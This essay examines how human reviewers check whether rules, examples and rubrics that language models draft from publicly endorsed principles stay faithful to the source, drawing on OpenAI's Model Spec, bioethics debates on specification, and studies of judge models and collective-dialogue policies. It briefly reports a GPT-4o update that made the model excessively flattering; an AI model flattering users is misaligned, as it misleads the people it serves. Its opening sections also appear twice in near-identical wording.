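# Human review of rules and examples that language models draft from endorsed principles

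## How a principle becomes rules, and what the reviewer checks

A model specification is a document in which a language model's developer describes, in ordinary prose, how the model should behave. The developer trains the model to follow it and tests whether the model does, and some developers publish their specifications so that outsiders can criticize them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. Its rival Anthropic guides its models with a written "constitution" of principles (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, 2026).

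Some of what goes into these documents comes from the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company has made many changes based on outside feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. People who take part in such an effort usually agree on a short source principle, which is a sentence, perhaps with a few reasons attached. This is too short to train or test a model with, so someone has to write a longer version, and a language model can now draft one in minutes. Everything the model drafts from the source principle is the expansion. A person reviews the expansion before anyone uses it. The difficult question is whether this review can establish fidelity, meaning that the expansion keeps everything people endorsed and asserts nothing they did not.

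### Why the short version will not do

OpenAI writes that "be honest" is a good value "but not a complete decision procedure." For example, when someone shows the model a bad poem and asks what it thinks, honesty and kindness conflict. The Model Spec has a rule against lying and a rule in favor of warmth, and OpenAI's written resolution is that the model should be polite but not tell white lies. The word "honest" alone doesn't determine that answer, since many decent people tell white lies and would have chosen differently.

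Broad goals have the same problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) gives the example of a user who wants help harming another person. The goal of being helpful favors the request and the goal of minimizing harm opposes it, so the goals alone do not determine what the model should do.

OpenAI grants that a model's intelligence can often stand in for detailed rules in mathematics, where there is a standard of success. But whether an answer is "helpful and safe" depends on how much weight one gives to each, and intelligence alone can't determine those weights. OpenAI also makes a political argument, which seems to me the stronger one. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", people who think the model refuses too much or too little have no text to dispute, and the model ends up making the decision.

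## How a principle becomes rules, and what the reviewer checks

A model specification is a document in which a language model's developer describes in ordinary prose how the model should behave. The developer trains the model toward it and tests the model against it, and some developers publish theirs so that outsiders can challenge it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic guides its models with a written "constitution" of principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

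Some of what goes into these documents comes from the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company has made many changes in response to outside feedback, including deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. People who take part in such an effort may agree on just a sentence, perhaps with a few reasons attached. That sentence and its reasons are the source principle. It is too short to train or test a model with, so someone has to write a longer version, and a language model can now draft one in minutes. Everything the model drafts from the source principle is the expansion. A person then reviews the expansion before anyone uses it. The difficulty is whether that review can establish the draft's fidelity, meaning that the expansion keeps everything people endorsed and asserts nothing they did not.

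### Why the short version will not do

OpenAI writes that "be honest" is a good value "but not a complete decision procedure." Suppose someone shows the model a bad poem and asks what it thinks. An honest answer might be unkind. The Model Spec has a rule against lying and a rule in favor of warmth, and OpenAI explicitly resolves the conflict between them there: the model should be polite but not tell white lies. The word "honest" alone doesn't settle this, since plenty of decent people tell white lies and would have chosen differently.

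Broad goals have the same problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) discusses a user who wants help harming another person. Being helpful would mean granting the request, and minimizing harm would mean refusing it, so the goals alone do not yet determine what the model should do.

OpenAI argues that intelligence cannot always replace detailed rules. It often can in mathematics, where there is an objective standard of success. But whether an answer is "helpful and safe" depends on how much weight one gives to each, and intelligence does not determine those weights. OpenAI also makes a political argument, which is probably the stronger one. If the only rule is "be helpful and safe", the model decides what that means, and people have no text to dispute when they think it refuses too much or too little.

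Rules are also useful because a model rarely knows a user's full situation, and because a rule fixed in advance makes the model's behavior easier to predict. If a model reasoned from first principles each time about whether to explain the code it writes, two users with the same request might get different treatment for no visible reason.

OpenAI's changes to its guidance give the objection some support. The company once told its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and dropped the advice when newer models learned to do so in training. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules because style should follow each user's language, culture and preferences. But the same edition added guidance on personal context, side effects and human oversight. So better models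 seem to need less instruction about form, but someone still has to write down what they should do when values conflict.

OpenAI also wants a rule to be definite enough to test, so that one reader can write an answer to a realistic prompt and a second reader can tell whether the answer follows the rule. A principle alone is seldom that definite. For example, two people who both believe in patients' right to choose could disagree about whether an answer that opens with a long account of the dangers respects that right or pressures the patient.

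### A principle beside its rules and examples

The October 2026 edition of the Model Spec is an example of a finished expansion. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) introduces the five values that organize it, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of this faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them."

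One rule under this principle is that when two instructions of equal authority conflict, the later one replaces the earlier. OpenAI gives the example of a user who told the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with him first, and place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, the model should not ask him to confirm, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026).

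The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), would have chosen differently. He thinks users should be able to bind themselves in advance, so that undoing the earlier instruction takes real effort. Both versions are faithful to what the user intended at one moment or another, so the principle is compatible with either, but the rule has to specify one.

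Examples can add just as much to a principle. In one from the same edition, a user asks the model to order chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI marks as good the answer in which the model finds a restaurant and asks whether to add a note about the allergy. It marks as bad an answer in which the model orders and ignores the allergy, and another in which it adds the note without asking. A careful reader who had only the words "be faithful to human intent" might well have thought that last answer was the best. The reader learns from the example, and not from the principle, that OpenAI rejects it out of respect for the context in which the user disclosed the allergy.

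Examples of hard cases teach more than examples of easy ones. OpenAI says that it prefers a few short examples, often close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, and the violating answer starts by asking the user to justify the venture ethically. Mowshowitz complains that many of the October additions have answers so obvious that neither a model nor a reader learns what to do in a difficult case. That is one reader's judgment, but a reviewer can easily miss this fault because every sentence in such an example is correct.

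### What a drafting model hands over

People wrote the Model Spec; OpenAI counts dozens of employees who contributed text. A language model can produce a draft in the same form, and the following invented case shows what such a draft contains. A panel of members of the public endorses the principle "respect people's right to make their own decisions about their health". The panel also records four commitments that explain what it means by this:

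- give people the information they need to decide;
- do not press one choice on them;
- accept a refusal;
- do all this even when the choice is risky.

A developer gives the principle and the commitments to a language model and asks for rules that a health assistant could follow. The model returns five sub-rules, a sub-rule being a specific instruction about behavior that carries out the principle:

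1. Explain the options and their risks.
2. Present the options without urging one.
3. Do not reargue after a refusal.
4. Give a short summary before the details.
5. Recommend a doctor in every answer.

The drafting model then writes scenarios in which the developer will try out the rules. In one, a woman with mild hay fever asks how a nasal spray compares with tablets, hears the answer, and says she would rather take nothing. For each scenario, the model drafts examples, usually a good answer and a bad one. Here the good answer accepts her decision in a sentence and mentions that a doctor can help if she has questions later. The bad answer goes back to the merits of the spray.

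The rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response, comes last. In the health case it has five lines, one for each sub-rule, and a response earns a point for each line it satisfies. (OpenAI uses the phrase "decision rubrics" differently, for considerations that the model should weigh in a gray area, such as whether it can reverse an action.) A developer with thousands of responses to grade will often give the rubric to a model judge, a language model that grades a text or response against a rule or rubric. The developer may use the grades as test scores, or may train the model that wrote the responses to earn higher ones.

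Each layer inherits from the one above it, so a reviewer who lets a sub-rule through also lets through its effects on the example answers, the rubric and the scores. Sub-rule five, for example, appears as a phrase in the good answer about hay fever and as a line in the rubric, and the judge then takes a point off every response that doesn't mention a doctor.

### The review, step by step

The review starts when the developer decides what to show the reviewer, which is at least the draft. A reviewer who sees only the draft can judge whether the rules are clear and sensible, but not whether they match what the panel endorsed. Adding the principle allows some comparison. The principle does not mention refusals, though, so the reviewer learns that the panel had a view on refusals only if the developer also includes the four recorded commitments.

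The amount the reviewer then has to read grows quickly. If the drafting model writes twenty scenarios for each of the five sub-rules, with a good and a bad answer for each scenario, the reviewer has two hundred answers to read. At two minutes an answer, that takes nearly seven hours, not counting the rubric. A reviewer short of time may read all the sub-rules but only some of the material drafted from them.

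The reviewer can reword a sub-rule, delete it, write a new one or send the whole draft back to the model with instructions. After any such change, someone has to update the scenarios, examples and rubric to match, or the judge will keep grading by the old rule. The source principle belongs to the people who endorsed it, so a reviewer who finds it unclear should ask them what it means. Choosing an interpretation without asking would be quicker, but the draft wouldn't show that the reviewer had made that choice.

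A reviewer's final sign-off can mean that the text is clear and free of contradictions, that the rules are good, or that the rules match what the panel said. A reviewer can attest to the first two without considering the third. OpenAI describes something close to the third when it calls much of its drafting translation, which makes existing work simpler and better organized "without losing the underlying intent". Approving a draft doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, even though OpenAI had a detailed specification.

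### Who does the reviewing

Often the reviewer works for the developer. A staff researcher knows how a model tends to read an instruction and what a judge will do with a vague criterion. At OpenAI, any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often these people reach consensus once they write the tradeoffs down precisely. Consensus among colleagues is useful evidence that a rule is clear, but weak evidence of what a panel of outsiders meant, because the colleagues may not have been there when the panel met.

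A domain expert brings knowledge that the researcher lacks. In the health case, a physician would notice that an example understates a tablet's side effects, which the panel and the researcher might both miss. Physicians also have habits about how to talk to patients, and may read those habits into the panel's words. The review also depends on what the developer asks the expert to look for. OpenAI combined model generation with expert human review to assemble test prompts for the Model Spec, aiming to cover both typical and more complex scenarios (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). But prompts that cover many situations can still rest on a misreading of the rule.

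The remaining possible reviewers are the people who endorsed the principle. They are best placed to know what they meant, but they are the hardest to involve because there may be hundreds of them, they may have meant different things by the same sentence, and few will have seen a rubric before. Developers have tried asking outsiders on a larger scale. In pilot studies that OpenAI described in February 2025, around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. The company said that the results informed some of its changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

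A panel member may read a rule she had never considered and like it. Her approval is a good reason to keep the rule, but it does not show that the rule was part of the principle she endorsed before the model started drafting. A developer who wants to know that has to ask her a separate question, preferably before she sees the draft.

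## What it means to add or drop nothing

Medical ethics had this difficulty long before language models began drafting rules. The field's most influential framework, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Few doctors would reject any of them, but a doctor whose patient refuses a useful drug cannot tell from the principles alone what to do. In *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a method called specification, which means rewriting a principle in more and more detail until it fits the case. *Specifying Specification* (Paulo, 2016) describes this as a highly acclaimed way to keep ethical theories stable, so that the detailed rules stay connected to the principles they came from. A reviewer of an AI-drafted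 expansion looks for much the same connection.

### Richardson's conditions

Not every more detailed rule is a specification. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out three conditions from Richardson, which one can call narrowing, substance and relevance:

- **Narrowing.** Whatever satisfies the new norm also satisfies the original, when one reads both as if they had no exceptions.
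- **Substance.** The new norm adds clauses about what someone is to do, or where, when, why, how, by what means or to whom. Rearranging the logic of the sentence or carving out an exception isn't enough.
- **Relevance.** The added clauses bear on the original norm and are not extraneous riders.

In Furlan's example, one way to specify respect for autonomy is to require doctors to follow the advance directive (the written instructions) that a patient left while still competent. This adds detail about whose wishes count and when, and a doctor who follows the directive respects the patient's autonomy by doing so.

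The conditions are stricter than they look. The health assistant's sub-rule "Do not reargue after a refusal" adds relevant detail to the panel's commitment "accept a refusal" by specifying when and how. But an assistant could stop arguing with the woman who has hay fever and still put the nasal spray in her online shopping basket. The assistant would satisfy the sub-rule without accepting her refusal, so on a literal reading the sub-rule fails the narrowing condition. The sub-rule would pass if it also briefly said not to act against what the person decided.

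The narrowing condition requires every reply that satisfies the expansion to satisfy the source principle too. The expansion therefore drops nothing, because it can't make a reply acceptable if the source rules it out. But the condition doesn't limit additions. Someone could copy the panel's principle word for word, with all four commitments, and append "and recommend a doctor in every answer". Every reply that satisfies the longer text would also satisfy the panel's text. Only the relevance condition could exclude the appended clause, and people can disagree about relevance, since seeing a doctor clearly bears on health but much less clearly on the right to decide for oneself.

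Richardson requires a specified norm to satisfy the original, but he also claims that specifying a norm "modifies the content of a norm". Furlan thinks these claims are incompatible. Read in terms of the two sets, they are compatible, because a narrower norm can keep all the original's requirements and add more. They are compatible only because of that addition, so a reviewer who wants an expansion with no additions is asking for more than Richardson's method offers.

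### Two specifications that conflict

Suppose one drafter specifies the panel's principle by writing that after a refusal, the assistant does not mention the treatment again unless the person asks. Another drafter writes that after a refusal, the assistant checks once that the person knows the likely consequences and then drops the subject. Each rule plausibly meets Richardson's conditions. The first drafter can point to "accept a refusal", and the second to "give people the information they need to decide". No assistant can follow both rules when the woman with hay fever says she would rather take nothing.

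Furlan makes this objection in general terms. A principle can be specified in many ways, so one needs a method for comparing rival specifications, and he does not think the defenders of specification have supplied one. Other critics suspect that the decision is made before the specifying starts. Carson Strong, who favors reasoning from comparable cases, holds that one needs such cases to decide which of two conflicting principles takes priority. Robert Veatch, another bioethicist, points out that people who specify seem to assume they can rank principles within a limited domain.

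The most persistent critics have been Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser. *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) reviews their long exchange with Beauchamp and Childress. They accept that people have to refine principles, but object that nothing in specification separates a legitimate refinement from an illegitimate one, so two people can use the same procedure, reach opposite conclusions and each claim to have specified the principle properly. They also object that each hospital or profession keeps adding its own content to the principle, until no one outside can know what "respect for autonomy" currently requires. In *Common morality versus specified principlism* (Gert, 2000), the three reply directly to Richardson. They argue that his version shares the main fault of the original, which is that its principles have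 no complete and public moral system behind them.

Their remedy is such a system, made up of moral rules, moral ideals and a procedure for deciding when someone may break a rule. The procedure is to describe the case in terms anybody could understand, then ask what would follow if everyone knew that people were allowed to act this way in such cases. This system might well produce better rules for a health assistant, but it would not help decide whether the rules match what the panel endorsed, because the panel endorsed a sentence and four commitments and may not know Gert's system.

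*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* defends specification, arguing that Strong's reasoning from cases works in much the same way and that applied ethics can't do without specification or something close to it. That is probably right, and it applies to AI developers as well, who have to write detailed rules somehow. But a method can be indispensable and still add content that wasn't in the principle.

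### The reply from coherence

On Annoni's account, Beauchamp and Childress answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that people who specify a principle start with moral intuitions, widely shared norms, laws and professional rules, and then adjust all of these until they fit together. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, justification in this process comes from the coherence of all the elements, none of which is the foundation for the rest. A specification is then good if it fits with everything else people have reason to believe. Rival specifications should converge over time as doctors meet similar cases.

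The test of coherence rules out some bad drafts, such as one in which an assistant accepts refusals of hay fever spray but argues with refusals of tablets for no stated reason. But the two conflicting rules about refusals would both pass, since each fits well with medical custom and ordinary decency. According to the encyclopedia, the most sophisticated accounts of wide reflective equilibrium, the version that brings in moral and social theories, give no criteria for choosing among those theories.

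Annoni is not satisfied either, because of who does the adjusting. A physician who specifies "respect for autonomy" so that she may withhold some information acts as advocate, arbiter and judge in her own case, even if she is sincere. Professional bodies do the same on a larger scale. His example is the World Medical Association's revised code of ethics, which is presented as universal although doctors mostly wrote and approved it. If only people already inside the system take part, he argues, reflective equilibrium may entrench their biases. The same concern applies when a developer's own staff review a draft.

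Reflective equilibrium also creates a problem for fidelity because it lets people revise the principle as well as the rules. If the fourth commitment, about risky choices, fits badly with a hospital's duties, a reasonable person may decide to weaken it. The result could be more coherent, and even morally better, but the panel did not endorse it. Coherence is a standard for whether a rule is justified, so a reviewer who relies on it can in good faith approve a draft that departs from its source.

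### Precision and recall

A reviewer who can't prove that an expansion is the only correct one can still check it in two directions. Starting from the draft, the reviewer takes each sub-rule and looks for something in the source that supports it. Starting from the source, the reviewer takes each commitment and looks for a sub-rule that carries it out. Two measures from the study of search engines fit these checks well:

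- **Precision** is the number of sub-rules that the source supports, divided by the number of sub-rules in the draft.
- **Recall** is the number of source commitments that the sub-rules cover, divided by the number of commitments in the source.

Low precision indicates added content, and low recall indicates dropped content. Here is the health example, sorted:

| Sub-rule in the draft | Commitment in the source | Result |
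|---|---|---|
| Explain the options and their risks | Give people the information they need to decide | Supported |
| Present the options without urging one | Do not press one choice on them | Supported |
| Do not reargue after a refusal | Accept a refusal | Supported |
| Give a short summary before the details | None | Permitted choice |
| Recommend a doctor in every answer | None | Added content |
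| None | Do all this even when the choice is risky | Dropped content |

Three of the four commitments have a sub-rule, so recall is 3/4. Precision depends on whether the reviewer counts the summary rule, since the panel's commitments neither require a summary nor weigh against one. Precision is 3/5 if the reviewer counts only sub-rules that the source calls for, and 4/5 if the reviewer also includes those it merely allows.

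Neither the summary rule nor the doctor rule has a commitment behind it. To tell them apart, a reviewer can ask whether any version of the assistant would have to settle the question. An assistant has to present information in some order, and the panel gave no reason to prefer one order over another, so a drafter who put details first would have been just as faithful. But an assistant doesn't have to mention doctors every time. That demand has its own rationale, perhaps caution or fear of lawsuits, which the panel never offered. It may even conflict with the commitments, since another suggestion to see someone could pressure the woman who has just declined treatment. A rule to mention a doctor only when the person lacks information a doctor could supply would have a much better claim to support.

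The boundary will not always be this clear, and a permitted choice can be important, as with OpenAI's rule about the user who wanted to stop ordering sweets. It is therefore better to report the counts separately (three supported, one permitted, one added) than to combine them into a single fraction, so that the panel can see which decisions someone else made on its behalf.

A drafter could deny that the draft dropped the panel's fourth commitment, because "Do not reargue after a refusal" has no exception for dangerous refusals and so already covers them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts for language models a dozen of the "canons" that American judges use to read statutes. One is that a reader should give every provision some effect and avoid readings that make it duplicate another. Under that canon, the fourth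 commitment must add something that the other three do not. It is probably there to stop people from reading in an exception for dangerous choices, which a cautious drafter, model or judge would be tempted to do, and nothing in the draft serves that purpose.

Neither measure is reliable enough to use as a target. The result depends on how the reviewer divides the text. If "explain the options" and "explain their risks" count as two sub-rules instead of one, precision goes from 3/5 to 4/6. Every item also counts the same, whether it concerns sentence order or a refusal of life-saving treatment. A drafting model could raise precision to 23/25, or 92%, by adding twenty sub-rules that restate the commitments in slightly different words, without removing the doctor rule.

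### Why omissions need a list

Added content appears in the draft, so a reviewer can find it by checking each sentence against the source. The reviewer may still approve an added rule such as "Recommend a doctor in every answer" because it sounds responsible.

Dropped content is hard to notice because no sentence in the draft shows that it is missing. All five sub-rules in the health example could be clear, sensible and consistent with one another, and the reader would have no reason to think about risky choices. The example about hay fever makes the omission even harder to notice, because it matters little whether the woman treats her hay fever. Her scenario seems to test whether the assistant respects refusals, but the assistant would respond the same way whether or not it respected dangerous ones. A scenario about a man with diabetes who decides against insulin would expose the gap, but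 only someone who already had the fourth commitment in mind would think to ask for one.

To check for omissions, a reviewer has to list the source's commitments and look for a sub-rule that covers each one. If the list is incomplete, the check can miss omissions. If the panel had recorded only "respect people's right to make their own decisions about their health", a reviewer might have counted one commitment, found it covered and reported perfect recall. According to He and colleagues, the way developers write rules for AI has a related gap. Legislatures and agencies leave documents that help courts work out what a law was for, while methods that train a model on written principles produce no comparable record.

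It is safer for someone who was at the panel to write the list before any drafting starts. A reviewer who writes it after reading the draft will tend to think of the topics the draft covers. If the drafting model extracts the list from the panel's notes and then writes the sub-rules, it can leave the same commitment out of both, and comparing them won't reveal the omission. The list should still be written this way if a model judge does the matching, or if the developer plants errors to estimate how many of them reviewers miss.

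### Can a vague principle be expanded with no addition?

In the notation above, an expansion drops nothing if *E* lies inside *S*. It adds nothing if *S* lies inside *E*, so that every reply the source would accept is still acceptable. If both hold, the expansion accepts exactly the replies that the source accepts.

Such an expansion can still be useful. "Do not hide a tablet's side effects from someone who is choosing between treatments" adds nothing to "give people the information they need to decide", but a model might not have drawn that conclusion on its own. Where the principle is vague, however, *S* has no definite boundary. For example, it isn't clear whether a reply that begins "most people start with the spray" presses a choice on someone. A drafter who writes an example marking this reply as good or bad settles a question that the panel left open. The drafter can avoid adding anything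 only by leaving the case undecided, but then the expansion gives no guidance where the developer most wanted it.

Several philosophers would go further and say that finer rules can never capture a principle of this kind. Furlan draws on the legal theorist H.L.A. Hart, who held that the words of any rule leave some cases open, so applying a rule always takes judgment. Furlan also defends the uncodifiability thesis, that no finite set of rules stated in non-moral terms can pick out exactly the acts that are, for example, kind. Kind acts share no single non-moral feature, yet people recognize new ones. John McDowell, whom Furlan quotes, thinks that however carefully someone writes the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong.

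If the thesis is true, no list of sub-rules about summaries, risks and refusals will cover exactly the same cases as "respect". Furlan's main argument for the thesis is that finite principles can't cover the non-moral facts, since those facts can combine in infinitely many ways. This doesn't establish the thesis, because a finite rule can sort infinitely many cases, as "divisible by two" does for the whole numbers. He needs McDowell's stronger claim that the cases follow no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the thesis shows only how limited human beings are at formulating rules.

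Furlan also cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a person who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Any finite stretch of the series fits many different rules, and so do the examples in an expansion. The good answer about hay fever fits "accept refusals" and "accept refusals when little is at stake" equally well, so a model trained on that answer alone could learn either rule.

*Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that anyone who specifies a principle necessarily appeals to human goods and evils, and so needs some theory of what is good for people. For the health assistant's sub-rule about options and risks, somebody had to judge that risks are part of what a person "needs" in order to decide, and that the cost of the tablets, or whether they cause drowsiness before a long drive, could be left out. The sub-rule's extra content comes from a view about what matters in a person's life,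 which the panel's sentence does not supply.

So when the source is vague, no expansion definite enough to test can meet a demand for no additions at all. A reviewer can reasonably demand that the source give some reason for every requirement in the draft, and that the draft label as a choice whatever the source merely allows. Both can be checked, though the first takes judgment because people can dispute what counts as a reason. The second is mostly bookkeeping, and the labels show the panel which choices to confirm or overturn.

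### How far five models read the same rule differently

He and colleagues, a group mostly at Princeton, tried to measure how much a short rule leaves open in practice. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, and 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from a dataset called WildChat. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged whether the chatbot's response in each conversation complied with each rule. The models received no instructions about how to interpret the rules.

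For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on a rule that responses must clearly recognize a right to universal equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination. A rule about indicating a desire solely for humanity's benefit came next, at 86%. The rules with the least disagreement included one against torture and cruelty, at 24%, and one about freedom of thought and religion, at 21%.

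These figures count a conversation as disputed if even one judge dissents, so both unclear rules and careless judging can raise them. If each judge independently made a mistake in one conversation out of twenty, some judge would dissent in about 23% of conversations even if the rule were perfectly clear. The figures for the torture and freedom rules are roughly that high, so they are weak evidence that those rules leave anything open. Mistakes at that rate cannot explain the equality rule's 94%, which is about what we would see if each of the five judges tossed a coin. The models need not have answered at random, since some may have consistently applied the rule one way and others another.

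Part of the dispute probably comes from how the researchers rewrote the rules. Anthropic's originals were for comparing two responses. Under one of them, the judge chose the response that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and He and colleagues turned it into a requirement that the response must support and encourage these things. Two answers about a spreadsheet formula can tie on brotherhood, but judges could easily disagree about whether either one supports it. The rewriting itself slightly expanded the rule by adding a requirement that was not in the original.

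The study is better evidence that such rules leave the answer open than of which rules leave it most open. The five judge models disagreed least about the rules on torture and freedom of thought, but when the researchers gave a single judge model twelve different interpretive instructions based on the legal canons, those two rules were among the five that divided its answers most. The study also had no human panel for comparison, and by October 2026 all five judges were well behind the best models. Newer models might agree more often, but their agreement would not show that they had understood the rule as the people who endorsed it did.

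Without instructions, all five models also leaned, on average, toward a broad, purpose-based reading over a narrow, literal one. The researchers tested this on conversations where the two readings gave opposite verdicts. The tendency matters for precision because a judge that reads "respect people's right to decide" broadly will find support in it for more sub-rules.

Telling every judge to use the same interpretive strategy usually reduced disagreement, but the size of the reduction varied by rule. On a scale from 0 (all judges agree) to 1 (an even split), disagreement over the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the judges treated anything the rule did not list as deliberately left out. For the rule about humanity's benefit, most strategies created more disagreements than they resolved.

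He and colleagues then tried to fix the rules themselves, which closely resembles the review of a drafted expansion. A small model rewrote the five rules on which the single judge's verdicts had varied most across its twelve strategies, with the aim of making those verdicts agree. Seven people compared each rewrite with the original and scored it 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, -1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. One method simply prompted the model for better versions. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safety. The new rule is clear, since anyone can tell whether a response contains a song, but nearly all the annotators saw that its meaning had changed. A majority accepted only one of the five rewrites from this method.

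The other method trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original wording. Most of its rewrites passed, and one version of the trained model passed on all five rules while bringing disagreement close to zero. He and colleagues caution that more consistent judgments don't guarantee that a rule matches what its makers intended, and the rewrites show this. The original rule on torture required a model to "discourage and oppose" it, but the trained model that passed on all five rules changed this to a requirement not to "promote or condone" it. (The paper's discussion describes this change in reverse, but its lists of original and revised rules agree on the direction given here.) The rewrite dropped the duty to oppose torture, so a neutral answer about medieval punishments would satisfy the new rule and arguably break the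 old one. The same trained model also replaced duties to respect privacy and freedom of thought with bans on violating them, perhaps because a ban is easier to judge than a duty to do something.

A majority of the annotators judged that the rewritten torture rule had kept its meaning. Every annotator said the same of another rewrite, by a model trained only on that rule, which required responses to "explicitly condemn" torture. The neutral answer about medieval punishments would satisfy the first rewrite but break the second, although both passed as faithful to the same rule.

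## How real projects checked their drafts

The annotators who judged the rewritten torture rule could see the original wording, but reviewers in real projects often had less to compare a draft with. Since 2023 several teams have turned public input into rules, grading criteria or tests for language models and published accounts of how they did it. The same questions apply to each project: what the source was, who or what drafted from it, who reviewed the draft, what record the reviewers compared it with, and whether the people behind the source ever saw the result.

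### Clauses that GPT-4 drafted and the public approved

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, wrote guidelines for AI assistants with the help of the US public. As part of an OpenAI program on democratic input, they ran their process once each for medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

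The source in each run was a set of written answers from 250 or 300 people. They read about the topic online, wrote what they thought an assistant should do, and voted on some of one another's answers. No one could vote on all of the hundreds of answers, so a statistical model estimated the missing votes. The team then ranked the answers by bridging agreement, which is the share of people who agree in the demographic group where agreement is lowest.

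Agreement figures are a less definite source than an endorsed principle. On one results screen from the vaccine run, 55% of participants agree that the assistant should give all available information, and 55% agree that it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. The figures add up to 110%, so at least one participant in ten agreed with both answers, or the model estimated that they would. A drafter who picked either answer could claim majority support.

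GPT-4 summarized the answers with the most bridging agreement and turned them into policy clauses. Its prompt included two examples of good clauses, one of which called for accurate, well-sourced information. Many clauses in the final policies are about sources, but participants also asked for sources, so it is hard to tell how much of the emphasis came from the example.

To check the clauses, the team calculated a justification score for each. GPT-4 and a text-similarity measure found the participant's answer that best supported the clause, and GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the answer implied it. The score is that rating multiplied by the answer's bridging agreement. For example, for a clause requiring the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies, GPT-4's rating was 0.8 and the answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the score was 0.48.

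The answer behind this clause concerns only users who clearly mean to make a health decision with vaccine information. It says the AI should favor reputable sources and stress consulting a professional. The clause applies to everyone, adds the links and the peer-reviewed studies, and leaves out the advice to consult a professional. The team's facilitators had the clause and the answer side by side, so they could have noticed these changes. But 0.8 is a high rating for a clause with that many changes, and a hurried facilitator might have trusted the rating.

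The score also misses popular answers that no clause carries out, because it only measures whether some answer supports each clause. GPT-4 usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the facilitators chose 7 to 15 that were diverse, coherent and well supported. Konya and colleagues describe no check for answers that the clauses left out.

Experts revised the policy next. Doctors pointed out that the medical draft relied on "trusted sources" without defining them, and suggested a ranking, with guidelines from medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The team added the ranking as a new clause. The addition was sensible, and many participants would probably have welcomed it, but it came from the doctors rather than from participants. In the final vote, 64% supported the clause, one of the lowest levels of support for any clause in the medical policy.

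A second group of 250 or 300 people then commented on the revised draft, and the team edited it again. About 1,000 more people then voted. The policy on medical advice had 75% support overall and at least 70% in every demographic group. These figures were 81% and 75% for wars and conflicts, and 78% and 72% for vaccines. Republicans were the group least supportive of the vaccine policy, so it had fairly broad support for a policy on a divisive subject.

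These figures probably overstate support somewhat. Only 26% of the voters on the medical policy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. Concerned voters were also much less likely to support the policy (54%, compared with 87% of excited voters). Reweighting the vote to match Pew's shares lowers support from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the problem and estimate that true support could be as much as 10% lower.

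### What a vote of approval shows

The voters read the policy and a list of reasons for and against it, but not the answers from the first dialogue. Judging by the participant counts, they were a new set of people, so the vote shows that most of a new sample liked the policy. The vote could have come out the same if GPT-4 had misread every answer and produced a sensible policy by accident. A faithful policy could also lose if the first 250 people happened to hold unusual views.

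One clause in the vaccine policy requires the AI to always suggest consulting a medical professional. This is almost exactly the rule that counted as added content in the invented health case, and 94% of voters supported it. Participants in the first dialogue may have asked for it in that form, but the answer quoted with the justification score asked for it only when a user was about to make a health decision. The vote would probably be high whether or not participants had asked for the rule in that form.

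Once 1,000 people have endorsed the text of these three policies, that text becomes the endorsed source, and it may no longer matter much how well it reflects what 250 other people wrote. This defense doesn't help a developer who asks the public about a principle, drafts the rules afterwards and never holds a second vote. Even here, the vote covered only the clauses, so anyone who drafts scenarios and rubrics from them has to check whether those drafts are faithful to the clauses.

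Konya and colleagues also asked participants whether they believed their contributions would end up in the right place and be used appropriately. In the first dialogues, 78% of participants agreed. GPT-4 had not drafted anything yet, so their answers measure trust in the organizers, not approval of the draft.

### Merging the public's statements by hand

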